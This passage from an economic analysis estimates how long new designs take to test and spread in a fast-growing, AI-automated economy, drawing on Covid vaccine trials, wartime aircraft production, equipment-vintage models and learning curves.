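The faster version assumes that the company recruits everyone within a week, gives the second dose four weeks later and then follows them for two months, which takes 96 days. It also assumes that enough people catch the virus in that time. Of the total 183 days, 131 consist of waiting for people's bodies to respond or to show side effects. AI could do little to shorten that wait directly, though regulators could shorten it by accepting less evidence. CEPI (2022), an international organisation that funds vaccine research, estimates that combining existing best practices could cut development to 250 to 300 days.

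Production added almost nothing to the wait for the first doses, because Moderna built up its supply chain during the trials. It signed up its main manufacturing partners in May and June, with government money, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Supply did limit the rollout after that. By the end of the year Moderna had delivered 17.8 million doses to the US government, enough for about 9 million people. It didn't expect to reach 100 million until the end of March, and one of the bottlenecks was filling vials.

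### Would deliberate infection have been faster?

In March 2020, in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed human challenge trials, which they argued could save many months. In these trials, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately expose them to the virus instead of waiting for them to catch it.

*A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (Berry, Berry and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations to compare a challenge trial with an ordinary trial for a vaccine with 50 percent efficacy. The challenge trial needs 250 young volunteers and watches them for two weeks after exposure. Approval comes 221 to 311 days after the start, depending on how long researchers need to prepare a suitable strain of the virus. An ordinary trial that can stop early takes 246 to 306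 days. The challenge trial therefore saves about a month if preparation takes 30 days, and nothing if it takes 120.

All of these times include 120 days to prepare and review the application. Moderna and the FDA needed about 40 days after the first cut-off for trial data, and Moderna's vaccine worked much better than the simulated one. Moderna's trial therefore led to authorisation 144 days after it began, sooner than any of the simulated trials.

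A challenge trial on 250 young people also provides little evidence about rare side effects or how well a vaccine protects the elderly. Berry and colleagues therefore add a 106-day safety study of 5,000 people. In their simulation, it runs alongside the 120 days of paperwork, so it adds no time. With the faster paperwork of 2020, the safety study would have been the bottleneck instead.

Preparation was slower in practice than in the simulation. In early 2020, the British government commissioned a group to develop Covid challenge trials, according to the *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* reports that the volunteers started between March and July 2021. Several countries were already vaccinating people by then, and regulators had also shown little willingness to approve a vaccine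 based on challenge trials, so the delay doesn't show how fast a determined effort could have been. Challenge trials could help a lot if researchers had a challenge strain ready on the first day, but they can't prepare one in advance for a new virus.

A blood test that predicts protection would save more time. Manufacturers update flu vaccines without trials on tens of thousands of people, because they know which immune response to look for. Nobody had established such a measure for Covid in 2020. The large trials of the first vaccines helped to provide one, so later vaccines could avoid the wait for trials of that size.

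### A record is not a minimum

Famous emergency projects are mostly successes. A list that included failures would show much longer times, and some projects with no end date. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but four decades of well-funded research have not produced an approved one. During the Covid pandemic, the German company CureVac made an mRNA vaccine against the same viral protein as the successful ones, but its large trial in 2021 found an efficacy of only 48 percent, perhaps partly because new variants had spread.

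It is sensible to estimate the minimum time for a new design from the fastest projects, but the true minimum may be shorter than any of them took. The B-29 took 45 months, for example, and nobody has shown that it couldn't have been done in less.

Talent was also scarcer in these emergencies than the size of the budgets suggests. *The Production Record* cites a finding that the time needed to expand management was one of the main limits on wartime aircraft production. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later, and they started with only a few experienced people. An AI workforce could copy its best engineers and managers overnight. It could also have worked out every consequence of an engine fire by the next morning. The histories give dates for flights and crashes but rarely record how much of the time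 in between was spent thinking, so we can't tell how much of the 45 months an AI workforce would still have needed.

The vaccine is better evidence for a minimum time because several of its waits have a biological cause and a known length. Six months is a plausible minimum for that design and that standard of evidence, but not for medicine in general. A vaccine that worked after one dose would be quicker to test, while a drug like rentosertib, which targets a slowly progressing disease, takes longer.

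Emergency projects are also fast partly because they get resources before other projects do. In 1944 the AAF gave the B-29 priority over all its other work and ordered parts suppliers to put the bomber first. Not every project can have that priority. AI could give them all enough engineers, but they would still compete for furnaces, test stands and volunteers until more became available.

An economy that doubles every year would grow about 13-fold in the 45 months between the B-29's contract and its first raid on Japan, while still using older designs. It would grow by about 40 percent in the six months of the faster vaccine schedule.

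## How fast could a proven new design spread through the economy?

A proven design adds nothing to output until somebody builds machines that use it. If engineers prove that a new motor wastes half as much electricity, the motors already in pumps and conveyor belts still waste as much as before. Some improvements need no new machines, such as a better control program that can reach every robot overnight or a better schedule that a manager can adopt. But most technology comes built into equipment. Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, estimated that new, more efficient capital goods account for most of American growth after the Second World War.

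### How much of the equipment is new?

A new design spreads as new machines come to outnumber old ones. Suppose the stock of equipment grows at a rate g, and a fraction d of it wears out each year. Each year builders have to add g + d of the stock, g for growth and d for replacement. The stock s years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−gs), and only a fraction e^(−ds) of the machines from that time still work. Machines of age s therefore make up (g + d) × e^(−(g+d)s) of today's stock per year of age. Adding up all the ages from zero to T gives the share of equipment that is less than T years old:

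share = 1 − e^(−(g+d)T)

The table uses 6 percent a year for d and assumes that every new machine uses the new design.

| Growth of equipment | Share with the new design after one year | Time to reach half | Time to reach nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 9% | 7.7 years | 26 years |
| Doubling every 26 months | 32% | 22 months | 6 years |
| Doubling every year | 53% | 11 months | 3 years |
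| Doubling every six months | 76% | 6 months | 19 months |

When the stock of machines grows 3 percent a year, two out of three new machines replace old ones, so a new design spreads mainly as old machines wear out. When the stock doubles every year, only 8 percent of new machines are replacements. The design can then spread without anyone scrapping working machines, because new machines soon outnumber the old ones.

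The average age of equipment, 1/(g + d), falls from 11 years in the first row to 16 months in the third. A weaker version of this effect appears in American data. *The Vintage Effect in TFP Growth* adjusts official figures to count newer equipment as better, and finds that capital grew much faster than the official rate in the 1950s, when investment accelerated.

The 6 percent figure is a rough average over everything from computers to warehouses. Binder also notes in *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* that much of what statisticians record as depreciation is obsolescence rather than wear. If only 3 percent of machines wore out each year and the stock grew 3 percent a year, a new design would take almost 12 years to make up half the stock. If the stock doubled every year, the design would take only about two weeks longer than the table shows.

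*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that production doubles every 10 months for four-legged robots and about every eight years for robotic arms. If the number of each in use grew as fast as its production, a design that went into every new machine would be in 59 percent of four-legged robots within a year, but only 13 percent of robotic arms.

### The first factory

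New machines can't all use the new design from the first day, because someone has to build or convert the factories that make it. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China if demand were enormous and money were no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. These figures assume ordinary human managers and workers, so an economy full of robots might be faster. Some products hardly need factories. Makers of small military drones for the war in Ukraine started in workshops and reached more than two million a year.

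If the stock doubles every year, a nine-month wait for the first factories would cut the new design's share of the stock one year after approval from 53 percent to 17 percent. Even reaching 17 percent would require the factories to meet all demand as soon as they open.

A design may also need scarce parts. A humanoid robot contains 20 to 40 reducers, which are gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force. According to Denain and Rivière, the world makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times as many humanoids as were produced in 2025. Tesla's current robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies moved to hands that complex, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. A better hand might therefore spread more slowly than a worse one until the supply of reducers caught up.

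### A delay measured in doublings

Fast growth shortens the time a design takes to spread, but the economy also expands far more while engineers are still testing it. At 3 percent growth, the economy expands by 35 percent in ten years. If output doubles every year, which is roughly Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy, a design that needs ten years of testing would arrive after the economy had already grown about a thousandfold using older designs.

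Other limits would probably stop that expansion first. The world uses about 18 terawatts of power, so a thousandfold expansion at today's energy use per unit of output would need about 18,000 terawatts. That is almost a tenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which Forethought puts at 200,000 terawatts. If growth on older designs stalls before then, a design that arrives in year ten could still matter a lot, because it might use less of whatever has run short.

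Spreading also takes longer in a fast-growing economy when measured in doublings. A new design reaches half the stock in a third of a doubling at 3 percent growth, but needs more than nine-tenths of a doubling when the economy doubles every year. In calendar time, ten years of testing followed by spreading to half the stock takes almost 18 years in the slow economy and 11 in the fast one. Testing accounts for 56 percent of that time in the slow economy and 92 percent in the fast one. Rapid growth therefore makes proven products spread much faster but doesn't directly shorten testing.

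### Known technology and technology in use

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, gave economists a standard way to describe the gap between what people know how to make and what they use. They asked why education helps growth. American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt useful innovations earlier, apparently because they could judge a new technique from farm journals, while others waited to see whether it worked for their neighbours.

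Let K be the level of technology the economy would have if every proven design spread instantly, and U the level it actually uses. In the simpler of Nelson and Phelps's two models, U is whatever K was a fixed number of years ago, much like the test delay in the earlier equation for inventors. In the other model, adoption is proportional to the gap:

yearly increase in U = c × (K − U)

The coefficient c measures how readily people adopt what they don't yet use. If known technology grows at a steady rate λ, technology in use eventually grows at the same rate, so λU = c(K − U). Rearranging gives the gap as a share of the technology in use:

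(K − U)/U = λ/c

If the adoption coefficient c is 0.1 and the rate of invention λ is 2 percent a year, known technology is 20 percent better than the technology people use. If λ rises to 100 percent a year, known technology eventually becomes 11 times as good as what people use. Faster invention widens the gap because adoption speeds up only when there is more left to adopt.

The extra inventions eventually make technology in use (U) grow as fast as known technology (K), but this takes time. Starting from that 20 percent gap, U would improve by only about 10 percent in the first year after the acceleration, 39 percent in the second and 86 percent in the third, while K would improve by 172 percent in each of those years.

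For technology built into machines, the age of equipment suggests a value for c. If the stock of equipment grows at rate g and wears out at rate d, new machines equal to a share g + d of the stock are added each year. These have the best proven design, while the older machines stay as they were. The average level of technology therefore rises by (g + d) × (K − U), which is Nelson and Phelps's equation with c equal to g + d. If known designs improve by 2 percent a year, the best proven design is 22 percent ahead of the average in use when equipment grows at 3 percent a year, and less than 3 percent ahead when equipment doubles every year. But if designs improve at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year, the gap is 133 percent even when equipment doubles every year.

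A very wide gap might also make adoption harder. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares Nelson and Phelps's equation with a version in which adoption slows when the leader is far ahead. In the second version, if followers invent nothing themselves, technology in use (U) grows at c × (1 − U/K), where K is known technology, so its growth can never exceed c. When c is 0.1 and known technology grows at 2 percent, the two versions give similar results, with people using 83 percent of the known level in the first and 80 percent in the second. But when known technology grows faster than c, users in the second version fall further behind every year, without limit.

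Benhabib and Spiegel tested both versions on data for 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the second fit better. It implied that 27 countries had too little schooling in 1960 to keep up with productivity growth in the United States, and 22 of them did fall further behind.

That record may have little bearing on AI, because AI managers could understand a new design as well as its inventors did. But distant technology is also hard to adopt for reasons other than a lack of schooling. A factory that has skipped three generations of machine tools may be unable to make the fourth, however well its managers understand the plans. If adoption works like that and c is 0.75, an economy whose equipment doubles every year could keep pace with designs that improve at a rate of 0.5 a year, but not with designs that improve at a rate of 1.

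### Catching up with its own inventions

When an economy has many proven designs it hasn't yet built, part of its growth is catch-up with its own inventions. If equipment doubles every year, designs improve at a rate of 1 a year, and adoption follows the Nelson and Phelps model, the average machine is only 43 percent as good as the best proven design. If all invention stopped, the average machine would still become 2.3 times as good over the next few years as builders worked through the backlog. This year's growth would depend much more on how fast the economy could build than on how many new designs its inventors produced.

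Spreading a newly proven design differs from China's growth after 1980, because Chinese firms could buy machines that others had made at scale for years. A design that passed its tests last month may have been made only on a pilot line. Its first factories still have to find the faults that appear in volume production, much as American shipyards discovered that welded hulls could crack. Finding those faults is frontier work, even if later factories simply copy the first ones.

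Invention also keeps adding to the backlog. A country that copies others slows down as it approaches the frontier, but here the gap stays open as long as invention continues, and the pace of invention still sets the long-run rate of improvement. Only proven designs count towards the backlog, because builders cannot yet adopt designs that are waiting to be tested, however many or promising they are.

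### Getting cheaper with practice

Producers also improve the designs they already make. A learning curve describes how a product's unit cost falls as the total number ever made rises. In Forethought's analysis, Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many times production must double to halve the cost. The last column converts these into the saving from a single doubling.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
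|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7–29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

Davidson and Hadshar don't trust the figure for robots, which comes from ARK Invest, an investment firm that doesn't publish its raw data. From the whole table, they conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If robots and the equipment that makes them cost half as much to build, the same economy can add twice as many each year.

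Suppose the first doubling takes a year and costs halve with every three doublings. The next three doublings take about nine and a half, seven and a half, and six months. Ten doublings take 4.4 years instead of ten years, so even more doublings will have passed by the time a design that needs a long test is ready. Much of the reduction in costs comes from small changes to tools and methods, which a factory can often try out within days.

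Learning curves become unreliable over such a large expansion. When Davidson and Hadshar extend theirs until robots use 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, the final doubling time is a few days on their cautious assumptions and less than a second on their aggressive ones. They also warn that growth could stall because some other kind of equipment gets cheaper more slowly. Construction time limits the gain from cheaper capital. If new capital takes six months to come into use, halving its cost raises the growth rate from 0.59 a year to about 0.98, well short of double.

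It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from making more units. Research and production have usually grown together, so some of the fall in cost may come from years of laboratory work. If a company fitted ten years of production into one, its costs might fall much less than the curve predicts, unless AI sped up the research as well.

A new design can put its makers back near the start of the learning curve. For example, an established motor might cost $100 to make, while the first 1,000 units of a new one cost $300 each. If costs halve with every three doublings of total production, production has to rise 27-fold to cut the cost by two-thirds, so the new motor matches the old one's cost after 27,000 units. By then its maker has spent about $1.2 million more than the same number of old motors would have cost, and it recovers that money only after making about 87,000 units in total.

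The maker would break even sooner if sales grew. At a steady 20,000 sales a year, breaking even would take more than four years, but if sales started at that rate and doubled every year, it would take 28 months. The new motor might also share parts with the old one, so that it would start partway down the curve.

### Why producers freeze designs

A design change can undo some of this learning. It may also force producers to stop production, stock different spare parts and repeat some of the tests. Producers therefore often freeze a design, refusing further changes until they have made a certain number of units. Without such a freeze on the B-29, crews had to rework finished bombers in the snow to bring them up to date.

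Converting a plant can be slow even for an experienced company. Ford needed eight to ten months to switch a plant in Louisville from petrol cars to electric ones, according to Denain and Rivière. If a plant spent eight months converting to each new design and then made that design for only six months, it would stand idle more than half the time.

How far a product falls behind during a freeze depends on how fast designs are improving. After five years without changes, a product is about 10 percent behind if the best design improves by 2 percent a year. If the best design improves by 100 percent a year, compounded continuously, the product is behind by a factor of almost 150.

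A fast-growing economy can avoid much of this dilemma by leaving its existing factories alone and using the new design only in new ones. When the number of factories doubles every year, at least half of them are less than a year old, so those with the old design soon make up a small share of the total. Owners would have to keep spare parts for several generations of machines. If they did convert old factories, robots that can change tasks with new software might shorten the work, though some start-up time would remain. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* lists delays that AI couldn't eliminate, including the hardening of concrete and the time a new chip factory takes to raise the share of its chips that work.

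### When a better machine is coming soon

Fast invention can also make each invention less profitable. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Philip Trammell describes models in which innovators pay for research only because they expect a temporary monopoly from a patent or trade secret. In these models, new products must arrive slowly enough for each one to earn back its cost. Trammell thinks AI itself may be an example, because companies spend heavily on a better model and customers soon switch to a competitor's. Similarly, a company that expects a superior motor to appear before it has sold 87,000 of its own would do better not to start.

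Trammell doesn't think this is what mainly limits growth. If he had to choose, he would say Jones's approach, in which growth depends on the amount of research, is closer to the truth. Competition can also lead to too much research instead of too little. A company may spend billions to reach the market slightly before its rival and win the rival's customers, even if those customers gain almost nothing from getting the product sooner.

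Trammell's argument is about paying for research, but buyers of machines have a similar worry, because next year's robot may be much better than today's. Whether to buy now depends on how soon the robot would pay for itself. With interest at 5 percent and depreciation at 6 percent, a typical machine has to earn 11 percent of its cost each year and takes about nine years to pay for itself. In an economy that reinvests everything and doubles every year, a typical machine earns about 75 percent of its cost each year and pays for itself in 16 months. If a far better machine appeared after three years, it could ruin the nine-year investment but would barely affect the 16-month one. If better machines appeared every few months, even the 16-month investment might lose money.

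If equipment can double in a year, an owner who waits a year for a better design gives up that doubling. The wait is worthwhile only if next year's machine does at least twice as much for the same cost. If today's machines can build next year's design, the owner who buys now will also have twice as many machines to build it with.
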